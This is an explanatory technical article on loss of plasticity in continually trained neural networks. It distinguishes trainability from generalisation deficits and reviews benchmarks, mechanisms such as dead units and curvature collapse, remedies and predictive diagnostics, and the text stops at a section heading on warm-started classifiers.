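# Trainability and generalisation as separate failures of neural networks trained on sequential data

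## What it means for a network to lose the ability to learn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples, and the training loss measures how far off the outputs still are. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss. It works best when all the examples come from one fixed source. In many applications, though, the data change over time. Datasets grow, words shift in meaning, and a program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) changes its own data whenever it changes its behaviour. A network in such a setting trains on one body of data after another, which researchers call continual learning.

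Two scores measure how well a network has learned. Training accuracy is the share of its training examples that it classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the share it classifies correctly of new examples from the same source. The scores can differ widely because a large network can memorise its training examples.

When new data arrives, an engineer can continue training from the old weights (a warm start) or train a fresh network from new random weights (sometimes called a cold start). A warm start seems cheaper because the old weights ought to hold something useful, but a previously trained network may learn the new data worse than a fresh one would. This effect is now called loss of plasticity, where plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Psychologists described the effect around the year 2000, before deep learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*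 (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) describes retraining from scratch on old and new data together as the most common practice when the new data is substantial, even though retraining a large language model once may cost millions of dollars.

A network can lose the ability to learn in two ways. It has lost trainability if it can no longer lower its training loss on new data as far as a fresh network can. It has lost generalisability if it does worse than a fresh network on unseen examples of the new data, which can happen even when it fits every training example.

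Both definitions compare the network with a fresh one because a falling score may only mean that the later data is harder. Dohare and colleagues faced this problem with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They began with five classes and added five more at a time, so the task grew harder at every stage and accuracy would have dropped even in a network that could still learn normally. At each stage they therefore compared the incrementally trained network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The incremental network was more accurate at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and finished 5% lower.

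### Forgetting is a separate problem

Catastrophic forgetting, a better-known failure in continual learning than loss of plasticity, occurs when training on a new task damages performance on an old one. A common measure of forgetting, which *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) adopts, is the drop from a network's best accuracy on an old task to its accuracy on that task at the end of training. Loss of plasticity is instead measured by comparing the network with a different network on new data.

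Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur separately. PackNet, a continual-learning method from 2017, protects old tasks by freezing the neurons that serve them. Eventually every neuron is frozen, and the network remembers its old tasks but can't learn new ones. A network that overwrites everything at each new task, but learns each one as well as a fresh network would, forgets without losing plasticity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes that stability and plasticity should be assessed together over time, since a method may improve one by worsening the other. An experimenter who wants to isolate plasticity can remove forgetting as a factor, as Dohare and colleagues did on CIFAR-100 by continuing to train on the old classes alongside the new.

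### The training deficit and the test deficit

Each of the two plasticity failures is measured by comparing a fresh network with a previously trained one on the same new data. The training deficit is the fresh network's training accuracy minus the previously trained network's, and the test deficit is the same difference in test accuracy. The train-test gap is a single network's training accuracy minus its test accuracy.

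Write $F_{\text{train}}$ and $F_{\text{test}}$ for the fresh network's accuracies and $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ for the previously trained network's. Each test accuracy equals the training accuracy minus the train-test gap, so

$$F_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{test}} = (F_{\text{train}} - \text{gap}_F) - (P_{\text{train}} - \text{gap}_P),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{test deficit} = \text{training deficit} + (\text{gap}_P - \text{gap}_F).$$

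A previously trained network can thus fall behind on unseen examples because it fits the new data less well, because its performance drops more between training and test data, or both. The contribution of each cause can vary widely, as an invented example shows.

| Network (invented figures) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test gap | Training deficit | Test deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
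| Fresh | 99 | 80 | 19 | – | – |
| A | 60 | 52 | 8 | 39 | 28 |
| B | 99 | 74 | 25 | 0 | 6 |

Network A has lost trainability. It trails the fresh network by 39 points on the training data but by 28 on the test data, because its train-test gap is 11 points smaller. Network B fits the new data as fully as the fresh network does, so its 6-point test deficit comes entirely from a wider train-test gap.

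A has the smallest train-test gap of the three and by far the worst test accuracy. Judging generalisation by the gap alone would rank A first, but its gap is small because it has learned too little for accuracy to drop much between training and test. This happens in real experiments. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) trained simulated robots and found a gap of zero in one environment where the agent earned zero reward. They warn that a small gap is uninformative when rewards are near zero.

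The deficits can also be negative. Then the earlier training has helped, which is what people who reuse pretrained networks hope for.

The identity is only arithmetic and does not explain causes. Suppose a remedy raises A's training accuracy from 60 to 99. Test accuracy may rise to 80 if the newly fitted examples reflect patterns that hold beyond the training set, or stay at 52 if the network has merely memorised them. In the second case, the train-test gap grows from 8 to 47 points. The training deficit is zero in both cases, so which outcome a given remedy produces can only be determined by experiment.

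### What became of learning speed

Papers usually cite Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) for the distinction between the two failures. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* lists three senses of "not being able to learn" in its introduction. First, a network may be unable to minimise the training loss on a new task. Its examples include PackNet with all its neurons frozen, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks, once the accumulated penalties prevent the network from learning a new one. Second, a network may still reach zero training error and full performance, but much more slowly. Third, it may reach zero training error, at whatever speed, but settle in a poor minimum, a set of weights that fits the training data but generalises worse.

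Berariu and colleagues studied poor minima in image classifiers that had already trained on part of their data. They compared the pretrained network with a fresh one "without constraining the number of updates", so that neither would do worse merely because it learned slowly.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, credit the same paper with splitting loss of plasticity into trainability and generalizability, as do Lillo and Cheney. This scheme has no separate category for slow learning. In practice, slow learning is mostly grouped with trainability, because experimenters tend to measure trainability after a fixed amount of training, when they can't distinguish a network that is learning slowly from one that is stuck.

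Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, offer a clear instance. They paused a reinforcement learning agent every 5,000 steps, copied its weights, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to match randomly generated targets. With $\theta_t$ for the weights at time $t$, $\theta_t^*$ for the weights after those 2,000 steps, $\ell$ for the loss on the random targets and $b$ for a constant that reflects the difficulty of the task, they define plasticity as

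$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random targets. The loss of plasticity is the difference $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$. The constant $b$ cancels, and what remains is a comparison with the network's own random starting weights, in effect a fresh network. The score can worsen because the copy gets trapped at a high loss or because it is still on its way down when the 2,000 steps run out. Lyle and colleagues plotted the learning curves to find out which, and in the networks they studied the curves had flatter slopes, not higher plateaus. In Berariu and colleagues' terms that is slower learning, although the number on its own would pass for an inability to minimise the loss.

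Definitions from 2026 again include speed explicitly. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) defines plasticity as the expected fraction of the gap between a network's starting loss and the lowest loss its architecture can achieve that training closes within a given budget. If a network starts 2.0 above the lowest achievable loss and ends 0.5 above it (invented numbers again), its score is 75%. The loss is the population loss, an average over the whole data source, not just the training sample, so slow fitting and poor generalisation both lower the score.

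Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, mix trainability and generalisation in a different way. They train a language model on a new language and sum its loss on held-out text over the course of training (the area under the validation-loss curve). A model that improves late can have the same total as one that never improves much. They also express each result relative to the same model's score after its first round of training, so a rising figure means the model has become worse than it was, though it may still be better than a fresh one.

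A training deficit is only meaningful together with the amount of training the network had, because the same network might show a large deficit after 2,000 steps and none after 200,000. The measures are still valid, since a network that needs ten times as long to learn may be useless if new data keeps arriving, however well it could eventually perform.

### Terms that change meaning between papers

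Plasticity is the term used least consistently. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use it interchangeably with trainability and say that this departs from Berariu and colleagues' usage. They say a network has lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. The loss need not be permanent, since a network may progress slowly for a time and then recover. Lee and colleagues divided the concept in two in the same year, and Clare Lyle is an author of both papers. In *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) also use one name for both failures, which they number type 1 and type 2. Usage was still unsettled in October 2026, when *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that some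 researchers define the loss through training and others through generalisation.

There is a decent reason for the narrower usage. Many reinforcement learning problems have no natural division into training and test data, as Lyle and colleagues pointed out in 2023, and a task with random labels has nothing to generalise, so only training performance can be measured. But a result from such a setting can be misleading when quoted as a result about plasticity in general. The reverse also happens. Dohare and colleagues scored their sequence of two-class ImageNet tasks by test accuracy, which would fall under either failure.

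The meaning of "primacy bias", the lasting harm that early training data does to later performance, has also shifted. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) list it with "capacity loss" and "implicit under-parameterization" as names that earlier work had given to one phenomenon. In the introduction to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) distinguish loss of plasticity, a declining ability to reduce the training loss, from primacy bias, the harm that early data does to generalisation on later tasks. A few paragraphs later, in the background section, they use "plasticity loss" for both.

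"Generalisation gap" has two unrelated meanings. Berariu and colleagues, and Ash and Adams (2019) in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, use it for the difference in test performance between a pretrained network and a fresh one. This is the test deficit with the sign reversed, so the gap is negative when pretraining does harm. Lillo and Cheney, and Lyle and colleagues in their 2025 paper, use it for the difference between one network's training and test performance. Network A is worse than B when each is compared with a fresh network, but better when judged by the train-test gap.

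Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) tried to unify the definitions in their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define plasticity loss as the final loss of the previously trained network minus that of a fresh network trained by the same algorithm on the same final task, with an optional limit on training. This specifies the baseline, and they count Berariu and colleagues' gap as a special case. The definition does not by itself separate the two failures, because it gives a single number, which is a training deficit if the loss is computed on the training examples and a test deficit if it is computed on unseen ones.

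### Is restored trainability enough, and is it needed?

If we treat the two deficits separately, we can ask of every experiment whether restoring trainability is necessary for generalisation, sufficient for it, both, or neither. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the link between trainability and generalisation was not well understood, and Lillo and Cheney still called it unsettled in 2025.

Sufficiency would mean that closing the training deficit always closes the test deficit. Network B is a theoretical counterexample, and the warm-started classifiers of Ash and Adams, which fit their training data fully but still do worse on test data, have shown since 2019 that the rule also fails in practice. A weaker claim is that in networks that have lost trainability, a remedy that restores it also recovers much of the test accuracy. This could well be true in some settings and false in others.

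Necessity is a little subtler, and here the identity does some work. Networks rarely do better on unseen examples than on the ones they trained on. If the previously trained network's train-test gap is at least zero, then

$$\text{test deficit} \geq \text{training deficit} - \text{gap}_F.$$

The fresh network in the example has a gap of 19 points between training and test accuracy, so a training deficit of more than 19 points forces some test deficit. Network A's test deficit must be at least 20 points, and is actually 28. A smaller training deficit may not lower test accuracy. For example, a network that scored 85 in training and 80 on test would have a training deficit of 14 points and no test deficit. Restraints on memorisation, such as a penalty on large weights, might conceivably produce such a network. A severe loss of trainability, however, has to be repaired before test accuracy can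 recover. Lillo and Cheney propose a similar asymmetry in causal terms, in which a network cannot adapt if its weights no longer change effectively, but one that still updates may fail to carry its gains over to new conditions.

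## Networks that stop fitting random labels and shuffled pixels

An experimenter can measure trainability separately from generalisation by giving a network a task with nothing to generalise. The usual method is to assign a random label to each image in a set, so one handwritten 3 may be labelled 8 and the next 5. No rule connects the images to the labels, so the network can lower its loss only by memorising each image's label, and it could do no better than guess on new images. After a fixed amount of training, the experimenter assigns new random labels to the same images and continues training from the existing weights.

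Every task in such a sequence is equally hard because the labels are always arbitrary. A fresh network would do about as well on the fiftieth task as on the first, so a fall in training accuracy along the sequence is a growing training deficit. A drawback of this method is that resistance to memorising noise, which is useful in most applications, may look like a defect.

### What each benchmark measures

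*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) sets up versions of the main benchmarks that later papers reuse. Random-label MNIST uses 1,200 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network trains on each of 50 tasks for 400 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16, which makes 30,000 weight updates per task. Random-label CIFAR uses the same setup with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

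Permuted MNIST keeps the true labels and shuffles the pixels. Each task applies one random rearrangement to all its images, so the top-left pixel of every image, for example, moves to the same new position. A person can no longer read the digits, but a simple network's design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so every arrangement is equally hard for it.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) introduced Continual ImageNet in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of their *Nature* article. In each task, the network learns to tell two classes of photographs apart. It trains on 600 images of each class, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and then classifies 200 held-out images. Before each new task, the experimenters reset the weights into the two output units to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

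Most of the other scores are online accuracies, meaning the network's average accuracy over a task when it classifies each batch before training on it. What they measure depends on how often images repeat. On permuted MNIST, each image appears once per task, so the network has never seen it in that arrangement, and the score reflects both fitting and generalising. On random labels, 399 of the 400 passes use images the network has already seen, so the score is in effect a training accuracy that is also higher when the network learns faster.

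| Benchmark | Data in one task | Epochs | Tasks | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label MNIST and CIFAR (Kumar and colleagues) | 1,200 images | 400 | 50 | Online, close to training accuracy |
| Permuted MNIST (Kumar and colleagues) | 10,000 images | 1 | 500 | Online, on unseen examples |
| Online permuted MNIST (Dohare and colleagues) | 60,000 images | 1 | 800 | Online, on unseen examples |
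| Continual ImageNet (Dohare and colleagues) | 1,200 images | 250 | 2,000 | Test |
| Continual ImageNet (Kumar and colleagues) | 1,200 images | 10 | 500 | Online, a mixture of the two |

Errors always jump when the labels change, and online accuracy includes that jump in its average even if the network recovers fully. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the training error on each task's examples at the end of that task.

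A network can also keep its trainability as measured by accuracy while losing it as measured by loss. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) trained a network on random-label CIFAR that still classified 98.6% of its images correctly near the end of a late task. Its training loss, cross-entropy, was 169, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives about 2.3.

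### How far performance falls

Kumar and colleagues trace the effect in deep learning to 2017, when Achille and colleagues found that a network first trained on blurred CIFAR images later learned the sharp originals much less well. In 2021, Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood showed that the effect sometimes appears only after a long sequence of tasks. Clare Lyle, Mark Rowland and Will Dabney reported in 2022 that some reinforcement learning agents lose the ability to fit new functions as they train, which they called capacity loss. Dohare and colleagues, whose preprint first appeared in 2023, wanted to demonstrate the effect over thousands of tasks without the complications of reinforcement learning. On Continual ImageNet, their network's test accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's. They plotted results for three step sizes, or learning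 rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The largest did best on the first two tasks but later fell below the linear network. Because these are test accuracies, the fall could reflect a failure of either trainability or generalisation.

On online permuted MNIST, accuracy rose over the first tasks and then declined steadily up to the 800th. Wider networks declined less, but even one with 10,000 units per layer lost some accuracy over 150 tasks. Several standard tools worsened the decline. Accuracy collapsed with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

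In 2025, Lillo and Cheney showed how much of the damage depends on the activation function, which is applied to each unit's pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative values by a fixed slope. On random-label MNIST, online accuracy over the whole sequence averaged 20.0% for ReLU networks and 91.5% for Leaky-ReLU networks. On random-label CIFAR, it averaged 25.8% and 98.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so a network that memorised the first six of 50 tasks almost perfectly and guessed on the rest would average about 20%.

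The gap was narrower on permuted MNIST (78.9% against 84.1%) and Continual ImageNet (73.7% against 85.3%). The two functions scored 72.0% and 72.1% when the networks trained on all the classes of CIFAR-100 together, so Leaky ReLU is not simply a better function. Its results also depended on the slope, and were strongest at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, which is much steeper than usual. In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues used Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 on repeatedly relabelled CIFAR-10 images, and those networks still declined.

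### Sinking pre-activations and dead units

If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is negative for every input, its output is always zero. The slope of its activation function is also zero, so gradient descent does not change its incoming weights, and the unit stays dead unless changes in earlier layers revive it. In Dohare and colleagues' permuted-MNIST networks, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks.

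To study what happens just after the labels change, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random MNIST labels, then reshuffled the labels and continued training. At first the network mostly lowered the high probabilities it had given to the old labels. During this phase, updates to a first-layer unit tended to push its pre-activation up for all the images or down for all of them, and the number of dead units rose sharply. Later the network began to separate the images again, and some units recovered. Abrupt changes did the most harm. Redrawing 1% of the labels at a time barely affected learning, whereas redrawing 10% at a time led to a rapid decline, although the total number of redrawn labels was the same.

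Pushing a ReLU unit's pre-activations upwards also does damage. If they are positive for every input, the unit passes them on unchanged and so acts as a linear function. Gradients still flow through it, but it no longer helps the network represent anything a linear network couldn't. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units". Leaky ReLU keeps units from dying, but it doesn't stop them from becoming linear in this way.

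Why do pre-activations sink at every switch? Nakatsuka and Kubo trace it to the previous task. Training aligns the output weights with the old labels, so that active units raise the scores of the old answers. When the labels change, those answers are confidently wrong, and turning the active units down is a quick way to lower the loss. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, they derive the expected downward push on the average pre-activation of unit $i$:

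$$\mathbb{E}[S_i] = \kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\sum_n K_n\,\varphi'(z_{in})\,\varphi(z_{in}).$$

Here $z_{in}$ is the unit's pre-activation for image $n$, $\varphi$ is the activation function, $\varphi'$ is its slope, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the output weights have aligned with the old labels. $K_n$ depends on the layer's inputs and is positive if they are all non-negative, as raw pixel values are.

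For ReLU, the product $\varphi'\varphi$ is positive or zero, so the push is never upwards. For Leaky ReLU, the product is negative when the pre-activation is negative, so a unit that has sunk far enough is pushed back up. With a slope of 0.1, the upward and downward pushes balance when about 4% of the inputs still give a positive pre-activation. The formula predicts the direction of the push better than its size. For every activation function tested except Leaky ReLU, it gave the right direction for at least 90% of units but accounted for only 13% to 60% of the push.

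They then subtracted the average from each layer's inputs, which blocks one route by which the push reaches the units. On random-label CIFAR, this kept online accuracy near 99% for 50 tasks, but accuracy fell to 63% by the last 20 of 200 tasks because the push was now reaching the units through the biases (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted inputs). When they also restrained the biases, accuracy stayed at 99%.

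Another experiment tested whether the flattened slopes themselves do the harm. Nakatsuka and Kubo took an early and a degraded stage of the same training run and swapped only the activation slopes that gradient descent uses, leaving each network's weights and outputs at that moment unchanged. Degraded networks with the early slopes gained 21 to 76 points of online accuracy on the next task, depending on the setting, while early networks with the degraded slopes lost 6 to 68. This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, though it comes from small networks without normalisation layers. On a sequence of real-label CIFAR-100 tasks, the network with both routes blocked did 6 to 12 points worse than the untouched one on every hard task from the third onwards, so the change that helps a network fit random labels may hinder it on real ones.

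### Growing weights and large targets

Weights also tend to grow over a long sequence, which can harm learning in several ways. Large weights often make the loss surface sharper, so that a step of the usual size overshoots. Weights in different layers may grow at different rates, so that no single learning rate works well for every layer. In networks with normalisation layers, weight growth also lowers the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues trained several architectures on repeatedly relabelled CIFAR-10 images for 15 million steps, and weight growth accompanied the loss of plasticity in all of them. However, the size of the weights was a poor measure of how much plasticity had been lost. In networks without normalisation, growth levelled off once most units had saturated, because dead units pass back no gradients to enlarge the weights.

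Lyle and colleagues also identify a cause of lost trainability that needs no change of task. They trained networks to predict random numbers from MNIST images, with the same constant added to every number. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even if those targets centred on zero. The networks had come to represent the constant along a single direction of their internal features, which was much larger than all the others.

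Large prediction targets arise in reinforcement learning because agents predict sums of future rewards. An agent that earns a reward of about 1 at every step and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99 has to predict values near $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Lyle and colleagues turned this prediction into a classification problem by dividing the range of possible values into a grid and having the network assign probabilities to the grid points. In their small test environment, this appeared to remove the loss of plasticity at that discount factor.

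### Lost directions of curvature

The loss surface can be curved in some directions and flat in others. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measure this curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that networks lose plasticity when they lose directions of curvature. They measured the Hessian's effective rank at the start of each new task. This is the smallest number of singular values (here the absolute values of the eigenvalues) needed to make up 99% of the sum of them all. On random-label MNIST and CIFAR, permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet, the effective rank fell when networks lost plasticity. They approximated the Hessian from the gradients of individual examples because calculating it in full takes too much computation.

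Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why missing directions would stop a network from learning. They analyse a simplified network whose output is linear in its trainable weights. Let $r^{(K)}$ be the vector of errors on the training examples after $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Then

$$r^{(K)} = \sum_q (1-\eta\lambda_q)^K\,\alpha_q\,v_q,$$

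where $\alpha_q$ is the amount of initial error along direction $v_q$, and $\lambda_q$ is the eigenvalue for that direction of a matrix recording how an update on one example changes the output for another. Each part of the error shrinks at its own rate. After 500 steps, a direction with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$ retains 0.7% of its error, and one with $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$ retains 95%. A network can fit a new task within its budget of steps only if little of the initial error lies along the slow directions. Prakash and colleagues call it spectral collapse when most eigenvalues fall close to zero. In classification, the relevant matrix shares its non-zero eigenvalues with a standard approximation of the Hessian, which links this account to curvature.

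Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way leaves their similarity unchanged. Prakash and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide version of their simplified network therefore has the same starting matrix for every permutation in Permuted MNIST. The shuffling itself can't be what makes later tasks harder, so the collapse must come from the weights that earlier tasks left behind. Prakash and colleagues also found that, among ordinary networks on Continual ImageNet, those with more directions of curvature at the start of a task reached higher test accuracy at its end.

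### Treating several causes at once

Lyle and colleagues concluded in 2024 that these mechanisms are partly independent, so a remedy for one leaves the others in place. A single remedy may be enough on a particular benchmark, but none that they tried prevented loss of plasticity in every case. They compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are harmless as long as they don't line up.

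Their preferred combination is layer normalisation with weight decay. Layer normalisation rescales the pre-activations in a layer, separately for each input, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which limits how negative they can become. It does not stop the weights from growing. Weight decay, also known as L2 regularisation, limits that growth by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, but it doesn't prevent dead units on its own. In Dohare and colleagues' permuted-MNIST experiments, L2 regularisation increased the share of dead units even though it reduced the loss of plasticity.

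Lyle and colleagues tested normalisation combined with weight decay on three architectures, including ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, changing the CIFAR-10 data in several ways over 20 tasks. Accuracy tended to rise over the sequence. On wildlife photographs from one camera location after another, networks with both remedies reached a lower training loss at later locations than networks with neither. In reinforcement learning, weight decay interfered with learning, so they kept only the normalisation.

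Later results are more mixed. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that layer normalisation alone left a network 17.1 points behind a fresh one on Continual ImageNet and 10.5 points behind on permuted MNIST, even with a tuned learning rate. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, normalisation with weight decay did well on three benchmarks but failed on the fourth, permuted MNIST.

### How the other remedies work

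**Continual backpropagation**, by Dohare and colleagues, replaces the least useful units while training goes on. Its measure of a unit's utility is a running average of

$$\frac{|h-\bar h|\,\sum_k |w^{\text{out}}_k|}{\sum_j |w^{\text{in}}_j|},$$

where $h$ is the unit's output, $\bar h$ its recent average, and $w^{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}$ its incoming and outgoing weights. The numerator is large if the output varies and later units depend on it. The denominator favours small incoming weights, which can change faster in relative terms. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the network's outputs do not jump, and it is safe from replacement for a set number of updates. At a replacement rate of 0.0001, a layer of 2,000 units loses one unit every five updates. The method kept accuracy from declining on online permuted MNIST, and on Continual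 ImageNet its test accuracy was higher on the 5,000th task than on the first.

ReDo, which Ghada Sokar and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a simpler related method. It periodically runs a batch of data through the network and resets any unit whose average activation is small compared with the others in its layer. It doesn't require a running record of each unit's usefulness.

CReLU (concatenated ReLU) changes the activation function to output both the ReLU of the pre-activation and the ReLU of its negative, so one of the two is active whenever the pre-activation isn't zero. This doubles the number of inputs to the next layer, so Kumar and colleagues adjusted the CReLU network to have as many weights as the networks they compared it with.

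Regenerative regularisation, or L2 Init, is Kumar and colleagues' own proposal. It works like weight decay but pulls the weights towards their starting values $\theta_0$ instead of towards zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Each weight is pulled toward its starting value with a strength set by $\lambda$. Weights that matter to the current task stay away from their starting values despite the pull, while the rest drift back and are ready for later use. Lewandowski and colleagues loosened this constraint with their Wasserstein regulariser, which sorts each layer's current and starting weights by size before comparing them. Individual weights can then change a lot as long as the layer's overall distribution of weights stays similar.

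Spectral regularisation, which Lewandowski worked on in a separate 2024 paper, keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix close to one. This value is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Prakash and colleagues' own method, L2-ER, combines weight decay with a reward for high effective rank in the layers' outputs, so that units don't duplicate one another. Without weight decay, the rank reward failed on all four of their benchmarks.

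No remedy has performed best in every test. Prakash and colleagues report that L2-ER kept plasticity on all four benchmarks they used, while continual backpropagation and spectral regularisation failed when CIFAR-100 classes arrived a few at a time, and plain weight decay failed on Continual ImageNet. Nakatsuka and Kubo compared seven existing methods over 500 tasks, tuning each by the same rule. On Continual ImageNet, they found that weight decay and L2 Init did about as well as their own centring method, which beat the other five. On permuted MNIST, the centring method did worse than all seven except layer normalisation. Differences in task count and tuning may explain why the two studies disagree about weight decay, but nobody has run the two set-ups side by side.

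### Which measurements predict trainability?

Each mechanism suggests a possible warning sign to monitor, such as the share of dead units, the size of the weights, or the rank of the features or of the Hessian, but these measures have a poor record. A reliable warning sign would be useful because training a fresh network for comparison at every stage defeats the purpose of continuing from the old one.

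Networks with many dead units did not always perform worse than fresh ones. On Continual ImageNet, Nakatsuka and Kubo's unmodified network ended up 28.2 points behind a fresh network at a learning rate of 0.001, with 90.0% of its last hidden layer dead. At 0.0001, it ended up 4.1 points ahead, with 48.6% of that layer dead. On permuted MNIST, capping the weights removed the deficit even though 91.3% of the units in the first hidden layer were dead.

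In 2023, Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images with repeatedly shuffled labels and found counterexamples to proposed explanations of plasticity loss. Leaky-ReLU networks lost plasticity while their updates grew larger, so vanishing updates could not be the cause. Tanh networks kept learning while the rank of their features fell, and a Leaky-ReLU network's error rose even when the researchers kept its feature rank high. They proposed Hessian rank as the consistent explanation.

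Two years later, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) gave a counterexample to that as well in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*. A network with weight decay kept a high Hessian rank while its accuracy collapsed to about 10%, whereas a network with the Wasserstein regulariser had a similar rank and stayed at about 65%. They found similar mismatched pairs for sharpness, weight size, gradient size and several other indicators. A high Hessian rank therefore does not guarantee that a network can learn. This is consistent with Prakash and colleagues' derivation, which gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for learning.

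Baveja and colleagues combine two signals instead. The first is gradient noise. Each batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient $g$, and they show that a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss on average if

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/B},$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single-example gradients and $B$ is the batch size. If the noise term $\sigma^2/B$ is as large as the signal $\lVert g\rVert^2$, the largest safe step is half what it would be without noise. The second signal is curvature volatility, which compares the fluctuations in sharpness with its average. When sharpness varies wildly from step to step, a step that was safe a moment ago may overshoot.

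Baveja and colleagues turned the combined limit into a scheduler that reduces a layer's step size whenever Adam's scaled steps exceed that limit, and tested it on 40 random-label MNIST tasks. Accuracy fell to chance with weight decay alone but kept improving when the scheduler was added. CReLU networks improved steadily with the scheduler but hovered near chance without it, whereas Lillo and Cheney report 89.5% for CReLU on random-label MNIST. Baveja and colleagues had tuned their settings on a single task, on the grounds that a system that learns continually can't go back and retune, so a remedy's reported success may depend heavily on tuning. Their evidence for the scheduler comes from one small network on one benchmark.

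*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can have high feature rank and still be unable to learn a new task. In one construction, a hidden layer perfectly distinguishes $n-2$ of $n$ inputs but outputs zero for the other two. With 100 inputs, its effective rank is 98. The new task assigns a target of $+1$ to one of those two inputs, $-1$ to the other and 0 to everything else. The network initially outputs 0 for every input, so its only errors are on the two inputs it cannot fit, and gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, remove nearly all of the loss in a single step. The example is artificial, but the problem is general because feature rank is calculated without the labels, and whether a network can learn a task depends on them.

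Their alternative, optimisation readiness, uses the labels. It multiplies the strength of the gradient relative to the loss by the gradient's reliability:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathcal{L}}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+V},$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $V$ for the variance of the batch gradient. The second factor is the same ratio of signal to noise that appears in Baveja and colleagues' limit.

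Wang and colleagues saved networks at many points in training and measured the fraction by which each reduced its loss on a new task in a given number of steps. They then checked how often each diagnostic correctly predicted which of two saved networks would achieve the larger reduction. On permuted MNIST with one step, optimisation readiness was accurate 91% of the time, the effective rank of the features 86% and Hessian rank 82%. The share of active units was accurate only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. With 100 steps, readiness and feature rank were close, at 90% and 87%, so feature rank is still useful in practice despite the proof. On an easier regression benchmark with one step, readiness reached 99% and the next best measure 77%. But readiness requires labelled examples of the new task, so it cannot be used as a warning before that task arrives.

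## Warm-started image classifiers that train fully and test worse

The best-known case of a network that stays trainable but generalises worse is an image classifier that trains on part of a dataset and then on all of it. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied it in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (first released in 2019, published in 2020). They were motivated by practical cases such as a social media company that may receive millions of new posts a day and would rather update yesterday's model than train a new one.

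### Training on half the images first

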